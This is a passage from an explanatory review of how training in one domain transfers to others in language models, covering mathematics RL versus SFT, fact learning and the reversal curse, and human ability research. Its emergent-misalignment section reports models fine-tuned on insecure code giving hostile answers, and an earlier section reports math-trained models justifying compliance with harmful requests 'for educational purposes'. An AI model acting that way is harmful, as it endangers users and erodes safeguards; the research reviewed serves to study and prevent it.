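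These distances fit the good transfer from mathematics to code and the poor transfer from code to knowledge. They can't explain why transfer works in only one direction, because J is the same whichever domain comes first. The paper suggests that transfer is one-way because unstructured reasoning includes the components of structured reasoning, so practicing unstructured reasoning also helps with mathematics. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the knowledge model's decline on knowledge tests.

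Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with a different algorithm, DAPO, and with a different base model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With DAPO, the model gained 3.96 points in mathematics and lost 1.27 elsewhere, much the same as with GRPO. The Llama model gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 elsewhere, and the second gain was small but statistically significant. The researchers emphasise that the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain results was about 5 points in all three cases. But whether training on mathematics slightly improved or slightly harmed a model's other work depended on the base model, and that difference would matter a great deal to a developer.

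### Learning the same mathematics by SFT or reinforcement learning

Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, coding, planning tasks for AI agents and ordinary instruction following. Most models that did well in mathematics showed little improvement elsewhere. They then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning improved in mathematics and on other tasks, including some that need little reasoning. SFT often lowered scores on tasks that need little reasoning.

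To see how much each method had changed the model, they measured the KL divergence between its token probabilities and the original model's.

| Training | KL on MATH-500 | KL on instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.372 | 0.283 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.084 | 0.019 |

SFT changed the model more than reinforcement learning did on both mathematics and instructions. SFT changed behaviour on instructions almost as much as on mathematics, whereas reinforcement learning changed it less than a quarter as much on instructions as on mathematics.

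One test prompt asks for a resignation email to the user's boss, with a title in double angle brackets. The researchers checked which tokens in each trained model's answer had a different rank in the original model's list of likely next tokens. Reinforcement learning had shifted 14 tokens, including the brackets themselves. SFT had shifted 158, many of them words such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", a habit carried over from solving competition problems.

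The raw counts exaggerate the difference because a model that reasons at length writes more tokens, so more of them can shift. The average shift per token doesn't depend on length in the same way, and it was 0.98 places after reinforcement learning and 10.6 after SFT. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast in the model's internal activity. This agrees with the mid-training study by Runwal and colleagues, who found that representations were nearly unchanged after reinforcement learning.

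#### Training on a model's own answers

Huan and colleagues attribute the better transfer to on-policy training, in which a model learns from text it has produced itself. Reinforcement learning normally works this way. SFT is usually off-policy, because the model imitates answers written by people or a stronger model. But SFT can also be on-policy, for instance if a model answers many questions and imitates only its own correct answers. They report that on-policy training transfers well in either form, so the important difference may be where the answers come from rather than the use of rewards.

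A short calculation shows why the origin could matter. Suppose a base model answers a question correctly with probability p. Let π₀ be its distribution over possible answers, and let π* be the same distribution restricted to the correct answers and scaled up to total 1. For any distribution q that contains only correct answers,

KL(q ‖ π₀) = ln(1/p) + KL(q ‖ π*)

The second term is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals π*. The smallest change that makes the model always correct therefore drops its wrong answers and keeps the relative frequencies of its correct ones.

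A model might write a correct short solution 18% of the time, a correct long one 2% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Scaling both correct solutions up fivefold, to 90% and 10%, gives a KL divergence from the original model of ln 5, or about 1.6. If the model instead learns always to write the long solution, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9. Both new versions are always right, but the second is much further from the original. Reinforcement learning makes the model's own successful attempts more likely, so it tends to produce something near the first version. SFT moves the model towards the demonstrations, even if the model was unlikely to write them itself.

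This is only a tendency. In the *Echo Chamber* experiments, reinforcement learning made a small model switch almost entirely to one style of answer, which moved it further from its starting point than the minimum. The calculation also covers only the question being trained on, not how much the changes affect emails or answers to legal questions. Staying close to the starting point isn't always an advantage either, because demonstrations can supply a method that the model might never find on its own, as may have happened in Wu and colleagues' Minerva comparison.

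#### Changes inside the network

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked inside the models for the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. They trained versions of one base model on identical data with each method, then broke down the models' internal activity into features, recurring patterns that the models use in combination. SFT quickly introduced many highly specialised features that soon stopped changing. Reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training and largely preserved the base model's features.

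The researchers then examined problems that the model could solve only after reinforcement learning, and identified a small set of features that mattered across different tasks. Disabling these features made the trained model generalise significantly worse, and amplifying them improved the base model.

These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation between features and scores. The base model result is especially informative because amplifying a feature can only help if the model can already use it. At least part of the transfer therefore seems to come from using existing abilities more reliably, which is consistent with many of the pass@k results. The features may not reflect a general reasoning ability, though, since a habit such as checking each answer could also help across many tasks.

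### Better solutions and longer SFT

SFT doesn't always transfer badly. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the usual poor transfer in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, which had no prior instruction training, for one pass over 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions. Mathematics scores rose substantially, while coding and science improved only a little and instruction following got worse.

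Training then continued for eight passes. Scores on several other tests fell at first, recovered, and eventually exceeded the base model's. Answers became much longer early in training, then shortened, and tended to be longest when scores were lowest. In the early phase, the model often tried one unproductive approach after another. Researchers who stopped at that point would have concluded that SFT harms other abilities.

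The solutions came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and Ren and colleagues kept only those with correct final answers. To find out what mattered in this data, they compared it with three alternatives. The first had the same solutions without the long thinking that preceded each final write-up. The second was NuminaMath, which has lower-quality solutions. The third had long solutions to Countdown, a game of reaching a target by combining numbers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B-Base.

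| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Code | GPQA-Diamond | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long thinking | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics without thinking | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown with long thinking | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

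SFT on NuminaMath lowered every score in the table, including those in mathematics, while SFT on correct long solutions raised every score. These differences are large, so a comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning also depends on the quality of the SFT data. If the data are poor, reinforcement learning will look better at transfer than it would against SFT on good data.

Countdown involves very little mathematical knowledge, yet practice at it nearly tripled the model's AIME score, while training on real mathematics problems with the thinking left out of the solutions hardly raised it. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned procedures from the long solutions, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach, and used them in other fields. Training on long solutions to coding problems also supports this explanation, as it raised the AIME score to 60.3%. That gain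 was about nine tenths of the improvement from mathematics training, so the model must already have known most of the mathematics.

Repeating examples also helped. With 640 training steps in each case, eight passes over about 2,500 examples led to a score of 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 46.8% for a single pass over 20,000 examples. Eight passes over the full set, with larger batches, led to 63.3%. Even 16 passes did no harm if the learning rate fell over time. A high, constant learning rate eventually lowered all scores, including those in mathematics.

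#### Measuring transfer as a ratio

A transferability index reduces results like these to one number. One version divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. After training on long mathematics solutions, MATH-500 scores rose from 77.8 to 95.1, a relative gain of 22%, and AIME scores rose from 14.7 to 66.0, a relative gain of 349%. The average of the two gains is 186%. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 61.8 to 74.4, a relative gain of 20%. The relative gains were 47% in code and 44% on GPQA-Diamond. These three gains average 37%, so the index is 37/186, or about 20%.

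The same data can give very different values of the index. It is 48% when calculated from gains in points instead of relative gains, because AIME's low starting score no longer inflates the gain in mathematics. It is 166% when calculated from relative gains without AIME. The index also becomes unstable when mathematics scores barely change, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Its sign is informative when mathematics scores have clearly improved, but ranking models by its size means little unless they took the same tests and started from similar scores.

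#### Limits and costs

Ren and colleagues found that smaller, weaker models trained on the same long solutions gained little or got worse, sometimes in mathematics itself, and tended to write at length without reasoning better. Some larger models also gained little or got worse in other domains. Mathematics training raised Qwen3-8B-Base's coding score only from 29.1% to 31.0%, and lowered the instruction-following score of InternLM2.5-20B, a model from another family, from 51.1% to 46.9%.

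Training on long mathematics solutions improved models' reasoning but made them comply with harmful requests more often. In their thinking, they sometimes justified compliance with phrases such as "for educational purposes". The decline in safety was much smaller when the training solutions contained no thinking. This is negative transfer of a tendency. The models didn't learn anything harmful from the mathematics problems, but the habit of reasoning past obstacles seems to have carried over to their own refusals.

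These comparisons are all between forms of SFT, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning on the same problems would have done better, but they do show that off-policy training can transfer widely. They also complicate the idea that a larger change to the model means more forgetting, because learning to think at length must have changed this model's output a great deal, yet most of its other scores rose.

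### Why the studies seem to disagree

Part of the conflict between Hu and colleagues and Huan and colleagues comes from what each compares. Hu and colleagues compare a model's performance on other tasks before and after reinforcement learning, while Huan and colleagues focus mainly on whether reinforcement learning does better than SFT. Reinforcement learning could easily do less damage than SFT and still bring no improvement in law or medicine. Both studies found that coding improved after mathematics training.

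The studies differ mainly on tasks further from mathematics, for which they used different tests. Hu and colleagues tested models on law, medicine, finance and tables, where the right answer often depends on a particular fact or a careful reading of a document. Huan and colleagues used science questions, planning and instruction following. Long, careful reasoning is more likely to help with a physics question than with a question about a legal rule the model hasn't learned.

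Model size may also matter. Hu and colleagues' main experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, while Huan and colleagues' used one with 14 billion, and the results of Ren and colleagues suggest that stronger models transfer more. Hu and colleagues report that larger models in their audit did not transfer better, but they compared only a few model families. In one of these, the finance models, the smaller version was built on Llama and the larger on Qwen.

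The most important difference is probably the model that training started from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B already wrote long solutions before Hu and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning, so learning to write them could not have raised its scores in other domains. A model that has only been pretrained, however, can improve on every test after any training that teaches it to work through a question and give a clear answer.

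Training InternLM2.5-20B on Countdown, an arithmetic game, raised its MMLU-Pro score from 34.3% to 47.5% but barely changed its MATH-500 score, from 53.7% to 54.5%. The game can't have taught it facts about law or history, and better reasoning should have helped in mathematics too. Before training, the model scored 20.9% on GPQA-Diamond, less than the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a valid answer. Learning to finish its answers in the expected form is a more plausible explanation for most of the MMLU-Pro gain.

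Learning to format answers can't explain all of the improvement. Qwen3-14B-Base already scored 44.1% on GPQA-Diamond and 77.8% on MATH-500, so it could usually give readable answers, yet mathematics training still raised its GPQA-Diamond score by 19 points. But this model, too, had learned to reason at length for the first time, whereas the distilled model already knew how. The two sets of results are therefore compatible with a large one-off benefit from learning to reason at length, followed by much narrower gains from further practice in one domain.

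### Reinforcement learning on several domains at once

If transfer between domains is unreliable, a developer can train on all of them together. Hu and colleagues tried this with their small distilled model. Code scores rose by 1.91 points, but knowledge scores fell by 2.17 and mathematics scores by 3.62. Mathematics scores fell further than in any of their single-domain models, including the one trained only on code.

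Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained their Guru models on a mixture of six domains using only reinforcement learning. On 17 tasks from these domains, the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters scored 7.3% and 7.8% higher, respectively, than the leading open models trained with reinforcement learning. This supports simple mixing as a practical method, but it isn't strong evidence of transfer. A model trained on six domains should beat more specialised models on tests from those domains, even if training in one doesn't help with the others.

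Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that the interaction between domains matters. Their method, TAC, repeatedly chooses which domain to train on next, based on how much the model is still learning in that domain and how much training there helps in others (transfer). In tests on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B with problems from six domains, TAC achieved the best average accuracy on both models. It scored up to 2.8 points higher (a relative gain of 10%) than a version based only on learning within each domain. Removing the transfer term made results sharply worse. When the training data were unbalanced, methods that did not account for transfer spent too much of their training on the dominant domains, while TAC remained effective.

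## Fine-tuning experiments on facts and on behaviour

Habits such as checking a result can carry over from mathematics to science, but a single fact applies to far fewer questions. A fact transfers if a model that learned it from one text can use it to answer a differently worded question or reason to a new conclusion. In early experiments, models often couldn't. By contrast, fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change a model's answers on almost any subject.

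### Invented biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's date of birth, home town, university, subject, employer and place of work. One of these people, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied Communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

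In the simplest version, the model saw a single biography of Anya 540 times. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half. If Anya was in the tested half, the model had memorised her biography and had practised answering the same question about 50,000 other people, but had never seen a question about her.

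The model could recite the biographies almost perfectly, yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on dates of birth, at 33%, and averaged about 5% on the other five attributes. A model more than five times as large, trained with 1,350 passes through the biographies, did no better. Rewriting the biographies raised accuracy greatly.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers after fine-tuning |
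|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, always in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a different order | 96.6% |

To explain this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each attribute from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With a single biography, the classifiers could barely read the employer until just before the text named it. The model had linked "Meta Platforms" to all the details before it (the date, town and university) and not to Anya's name, which is all that a question supplies. The date of birth directly followed the name in every biography, which would explain why the model recalled it more often. With five reworded and shuffled biographies, the classifiers could read all six attributes almost as soon as the name appeared.

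Accuracy also depended on when the model saw the questions. When pretraining included the biographies along with questions about half of the people, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly, even with only one biography per person. Including varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one. Although one person's birthplace doesn't help predict another's, learning to store some people's facts under their names seems to help the model do the same for others.

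These models had at most 682 million parameters and were trained only on biographies. Web text describes well-known people in many ways, so the failure probably matters most for obscure facts that appear in only one form in the training data.

### Facts learned in one direction

Different wordings of a fact don't help if they all present it in the same direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on facts about fictitious celebrities. Thirty facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another 30 put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all in the same direction.

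| Order in training | Same order in the question | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When asked who directed the film, the model gave Daphne Barrington's name no higher probability than a random name. Adding facts about other celebrities, stated in both directions, to the fine-tuning data didn't help. Models can answer the reversed question when the original sentence is in the prompt, so the failure isn't an inability to reason.

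Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in training. The 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the first direction, so the figure for all the celebrities would probably have been lower.

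*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) offers one theoretical explanation. In a simplified network, the forward and reverse associations occupy different blocks of weights, and training on the forward direction leaves the reverse block at zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues had already tried a practical remedy in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024). They trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact, and these models did much better on reversed questions. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), which examined other forms of two-way training, found signs that models store two separate entries instead of one fact usable in both directions. Such training supplies the second direction, so its success isn't really transfer from the first.

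### New facts and wrong answers

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it worse at recalling facts it learned earlier. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested a base model, PaLM 2-S, on each question with ten different prompts. For each prompt, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers across all ten prompts was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

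The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped early, before it had learned most of them, they did almost no harm. With further training, accuracy on other questions fell roughly in line with

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. Suppose half of the examples are unknown. When the model has learned all the known ones and none of the others, the formula gives about 40.6%. When it has learned everything, the figure is 36.4%.

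Accuracy fell most when every training example was unknown, to 37.5% with early stopping and 25.8% once the model had learned the whole set. On questions that the base model had always answered correctly, accuracy dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%. Learning the new facts did not help the model with other unknown facts either, and its accuracy on those reached only 3.2%.

So training on the new facts affected the model's other answers, but the content of those facts did not spread. The conjecture behind the experiment is that the model learns a habit of giving answers that have no basis in what it knows. Another possibility is interference. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. The accuracy scores can't distinguish between the two explanations. The training was also more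 intensive than ordinary fine-tuning, with about 50 passes through the same examples until the model knew every one.

### The same information in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues had noticed that models could reverse a fact given in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) systematically compared learning from the prompt with fine-tuning in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either through fine-tuning or by putting the training documents in the prompt. For the largest datasets, which were repetitive, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents. Most of the material used nonsense words so that the model couldn't rely on earlier knowledge.

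| Material | Example of an inference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues' celebrities | From a description back to the name | Prompt almost perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| 100 comparisons | "Femp are more dangerous than glon", so glon are less dangerous than femp | Prompt better, by a smaller margin |
| 69 syllogisms | All glon are yomp and all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp | Prompt much better, fine-tuning above chance |
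| A hierarchy of 110 categories | Reversals and syllogisms within one connected body of facts | Prompt moderately better |

The fine-tuned model scored near zero on the celebrities, although guessing among the four names offered would score 25%. It always chose names it had been trained to produce, and these were the wrong options. The test therefore measured a strong bias towards particular names as well as a failure to reverse the fact.

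Fine-tuning did better when the facts were connected. In the hierarchy, the model answered some reversed questions correctly without special help. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts in the training set gave the model another way to infer the answer. For example, if a model has learned that birds include eagles, a separate statement that eagles have wings makes it easier to conclude that an eagle is a bird. Inferences about a category remained hard under both methods when the documents stated only its parent category.

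Their remedy uses a model's ability to reason about text in its prompt to improve the training data. Before fine-tuning, a model rephrases and reverses each sentence, then reads the whole dataset and writes out what follows from each document. Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset worked much better than fine-tuning on the original, and in many cases better than putting the documents in the prompt. Splitting the documents into single sentences helped further, perhaps because a model learns little from a statement that the preceding text already makes predictable.

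This is useful in practice, but the enlarged dataset contains many of the tested conclusions, so the model has less to infer, as with reverse training. The comparison also covers only one family of models. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller Gemini model did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning, so the advantage of putting documents in the prompt depends on how well the model can use a long prompt.

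#### An invented procedure

Lampinen and colleagues also taught the model a skill, an invented operation loosely based on differentiation in calculus. One of its rules adds the exponent to the coefficient and then adds two to the exponent, so 3x⁴ becomes 7x⁶. The training examples combined some types of function, and the test used combinations the model hadn't seen.

With few examples, putting them in the prompt again worked better than fine-tuning. But the model did about as well on new combinations as on fresh examples of familiar ones. This transfer was broader than with reversed facts, and it fits the results on reasoning skills in other domains. The researchers call these experiments preliminary. Their scores measured how much of the answer's text matched the correct one, so a partly wrong answer earned partial credit.

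### Adding facts that a model can reason with

Developers often need a model to learn from a small set of documents, such as a company's manuals. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes EntiGraph, a method for enlarging such a set. A language model lists the people, places and ideas in the documents and then writes new texts about how they are related. This turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. Further pretraining on the new texts gave 80% of the improvement that came from having the original documents available during the test. Simple rephrasing soon stopped helping. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) found a similar plateau for paraphrases and generated questions, while its own method of generating study material kept improving results up to 4 billion words.

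A model should be able to reason with a new fact as well as recall it. For example, a model taught that Robert Sterling, an invented person, is the new chief executive of McDonald's should also be able to give the slogan of the company that Sterling leads. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, taught Qwen3-32B realistic updates of this kind. In their method, a copy of the model reads a background story about the new fact and answers questions that depend on it. The model being trained learns to match those answers, usually without seeing the story. The table compares this method with three others when the models answer without writing out any reasoning.

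| Training | Reworded direct questions | Questions that need a new fact indirectly | Questions that need two or three new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, which edits selected weights | 63.2% | 4.3% | 15.6% |
| SFT on direct questions | 100% | 86.5% | 36.5% |
| Story method with direct questions | 98.2% | 88.7% | 62.5% |
| Story method with multi-step questions | 99.4% | 93.8% | 71.9% |

Gao and colleagues emphasise practice at multi-step questions, but on the hardest questions most of the gain came from switching from ordinary SFT to the story method, which added 26 points even with direct questions. Multi-step practice added another 9. Ordinary SFT also did well when a question needed a new fact only indirectly. The claim that models can't reason with fine-tuned facts is therefore too strong, at least for a 32-billion-parameter model that has seen the facts in varied questions.

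Other work is less encouraging about teaching this ability late in training. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) surveys earlier experiments in which models know two facts separately but fail to combine them, sometimes because later layers of the network don't use the linking fact that earlier layers have retrieved. A later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), argues that models struggle even to compare or classify stored facts unless they write them down first, and that a short post-training stage is too late to change this. Gao and colleagues' success is compatible with this argument, because Qwen3-32B may have learned to combine facts during its long pretraining.

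#### Active and inert facts

Whether a new fact spreads also depends on the old knowledge it builds on. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took relations that models already knew, such as the continent of each place, and replaced the answers with arbitrary labels. Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned models on the labels for some places, such as "crab" for Paris, without mentioning continents, and then tested them on places left out of training, such as Munich. A model can label Munich correctly only if it uses what it already knows about continents.

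Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how well a simple linear classifier could read the continent from the model's internal state at the word "Paris". Across 70 relations, this measure correlated with success on the untrained cases at 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common subjects such as Paris were in pretraining text, and the size of the relation. They call a fact "active" if it supports new learning in this way and "inert" if the model can only recall it.

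The study doesn't vary how readable a relation is, so something else could cause both readability and transfer. The biography experiments partly address this, since rewriting the pretraining text made facts easier to read from a person's name, and fine-tuning then worked.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported a very different result in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. This became known as emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that later researchers reproduced it in several model families and sizes, even with a rank-1 adapter, one of the smallest possible additions to a model's weights.

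The most informative control presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Since the code was nearly identical, the change in the model's other answers must have come from the intention that the examples implied rather than from learning to write the code.

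The main explanation is that the training activates a character the model already knows how to imitate. Pretraining text contains many villains and cynics, and a model needs some representation of how they talk to predict their words. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" pattern in the model's internal activity. This pattern was strongest in quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Artificially activating it in the original model, without fine-tuning, made the model more likely to give misaligned answers.

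The study of a persona subspace tested this explanation in both directions. Its authors found a small set of directions in the original model's internal activity that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 and h is the model's state, then

h′ = h − UUᵀh

is the state with that component removed. Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Removing the component throughout fine-tuning reduced this to 0.0%, and adding it to the untouched model produced rates of up to 45.4%. As a control, the authors applied the same operation to the weight updates, and the rate stayed at 26.6%. The contrast between these rates means more than the rates themselves, which depend heavily on which questions the researchers ask.

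#### How far the behaviour spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often a trained behaviour appears inside and outside the domain of training. Across many training settings, the two rates approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(outside) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(inside)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. With invented values of a = −1 and b = 1, a model that shows the behaviour 84% of the time inside the domain shows it 50% of the time outside. If the first rate falls to 50%, the second falls to 16%.

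Qwen and Llama models of different sizes fell on approximately the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along this line, so it reduced the spread of the trained behaviour mainly by weakening the behaviour. For unsafe behaviour, fine-tuning only the later layers lowered the slope. If the slope b were 0.5 in the example, a rate of 84% inside the domain would correspond to only 31% outside it.

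The spread is broad but uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites several studies in which training prompts that openly described the unwanted trait made it less likely to appear elsewhere. The security-course control may have worked similarly.

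#### Doubts about the effect

Some of the published evidence is fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few examples of good behaviour seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. It also found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which measured rates of misalignment changed considerably when different judges scored the same answers, and points out that a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned.

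These problems make individual rates unreliable, but they don't easily explain how one set of directions could both prevent the effect and produce it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the reason for the broad spread as contested. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) mentions one alternative, that general misalignment is easier to produce through fine-tuning than misalignment limited to one task. This is compatible with the persona explanation, since a single shift towards an existing character might be simpler than a rule about when to adopt it.

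### Why a tendency might spread further than a fact

The experiments suggest that if a model already represents a tendency, a little data can activate it across many subjects, while a new fact may remain tied to the form in which the model learned it. This is plausible because the two require different amounts of information. In the biographies, a date of birth was one of 67,200 possibilities, so storing it takes about 16 bits for each person. Choosing between a helpful character and a malicious one takes about one bit, and that choice affects every answer.

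The contrast is partly due to how researchers measure success. They can report broad transfer of misalignment when a quarter of the answers change, but they count a reversed fact only if the model produces the exact name. Even so, a more lenient score would not have shown transfer in Berglund and colleagues' experiment, because the correct name didn't become even slightly more probable.

Whether training spreads to other cases may depend more on how the model already represents the relevant knowledge than on whether it is taught a fact or a tendency. Mehri and Schütze's arbitrary labels were new facts, yet the model extended them to untrained cases when it already organised the relevant knowledge in a readable way. Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on facts and changed its behaviour on other questions. Tendencies do not always spread, as the security-course control showed.

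There is fairly strong evidence that existing representations allow misalignment to spread, because researchers have intervened on those representations directly. The evidence is weaker for tendencies in general, because these experiments concern characters that pretraining text describes at length. A better test would be to teach one model several tendencies and several new facts, both varying in how well the model already represents them, and measure how far each spreads on a common scale.

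## Studies of people: why abilities correlate and what training changes

Psychologists study how human abilities depend on each other by comparing people's scores on different tests, and by training people in one skill and then testing them on others. People who score well on one test tend to score well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold. But people who get better at one task through practice rarely get much better at unrelated ones. These two findings look contradictory at first.

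### The hierarchy of abilities

The positive correlations that Charles Spearman reported in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) linked schoolchildren's marks with their ability to tell apart similar sounds, weights and shades. He came to treat each score as a mixture of g and an ability specific to that test:

score on test i = λᵢ · g + sᵢ

When scores and g are standardized, λᵢ is the correlation between test i and g, called the test's loading. If the specific parts sᵢ are uncorrelated with each other, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 should therefore have pairwise correlations of 0.56, 0.40 and 0.35.

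The positive correlations extend to a wide range of tests. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *If you are good at one intelligence task*, gave participants random selections from 62 tasks. Of the 1,891 pairs of tasks, 98% correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.41. Even the task least related to the others had an average correlation of 0.18 with them. The typical participant did only six or seven tasks, so some individual correlations may be imprecise.

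A single factor doesn't fully explain the correlations between tests, because some tests correlate more closely than their loadings on that factor predict. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, analysed ten tests taken by 1,091 people aged about 70. Two tests of how quickly people match symbols correlated at 0.62, and two tests of verbal memory correlated at 0.48, but one of the verbal memory tests correlated at only 0.16 with a test of memory for positions.

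In his 1993 survey of such studies, John Carroll arranged abilities in three levels to account for these clusters. Narrow abilities, such as speed at comparing symbols, are at the bottom, broad abilities, such as processing speed, are in the middle, and g is at the top. Suppose two broad abilities load on g at 0.8 and 0.7, and every test loads at 0.8 on its own broad ability. Two tests of the same broad ability then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Tests of different broad abilities are linked only through g, so they correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.36.

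Raymond Cattell had already distinguished two of the broad abilities. People use fluid ability on unfamiliar problems, such as finding the missing piece of an abstract pattern, while crystallised ability consists of knowledge and practised skills, such as vocabulary. Fluid ability peaks in early adulthood, whereas crystallised ability tends to keep growing. Cattell thought that people use fluid ability to acquire crystallised ability, so if two children have the same lessons, the one with more fluid ability will learn more words. If he was right, reasoning should help vocabulary grow, but vocabulary should do little to improve reasoning.

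### g as a summary and g as a cause

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) separates two meanings of g. The first is a statistical summary, which the paper compares to an economic index that summarises figures that rise and fall together but doesn't cause any company to prosper. The second is a cause, a real quantity that differs between people and drives their scores, as temperature drives the correlated readings of several thermometers. As a summary, g is well established and useful for prediction whatever explains it, but the claim that g is a cause needs further evidence.

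Researchers have looked for that quantity in reaction time, the speed of nerve signals, brain size, working memory and the brain's use of glucose. Many of these correlate with test scores, but none is generally accepted as the single cause. Explanations without a single cause are therefore worth taking seriously, though one may still exist.

In Spearman's equation, practice that raises only sᵢ improves the score on test i and no other, even if g is a real cause. Practice would have to raise g itself to improve scores on every test, and each score would then rise in proportion to the test's loading on g.

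### Correlations without a common cause

#### Sampling many small elements

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear even if there is no general ability. Suppose the mind has N small elements, which vary independently between people with a variance of 1, and a test score is the sum of the elements that the test uses. Two tests each draw half of the elements at random. Each score then has a variance of N/2. Any given element has a one in four chance of being in both tests, so they share N/4 elements on average, and this is the covariance of their scores. The correlation is

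r = (N/4) / √(N/2 · N/2) = 1/2

With 100 elements, for example, each test uses 50, and about 25 of those are common to both. More generally, two tests that use fractions pᵢ and pⱼ of the elements correlate at √pᵢ · √pⱼ. This is Spearman's product rule, with √p as the loading. A test that uses 64% of the elements has a loading of 0.8, and a factor analyst would find a strong g even though the scores have no single source.

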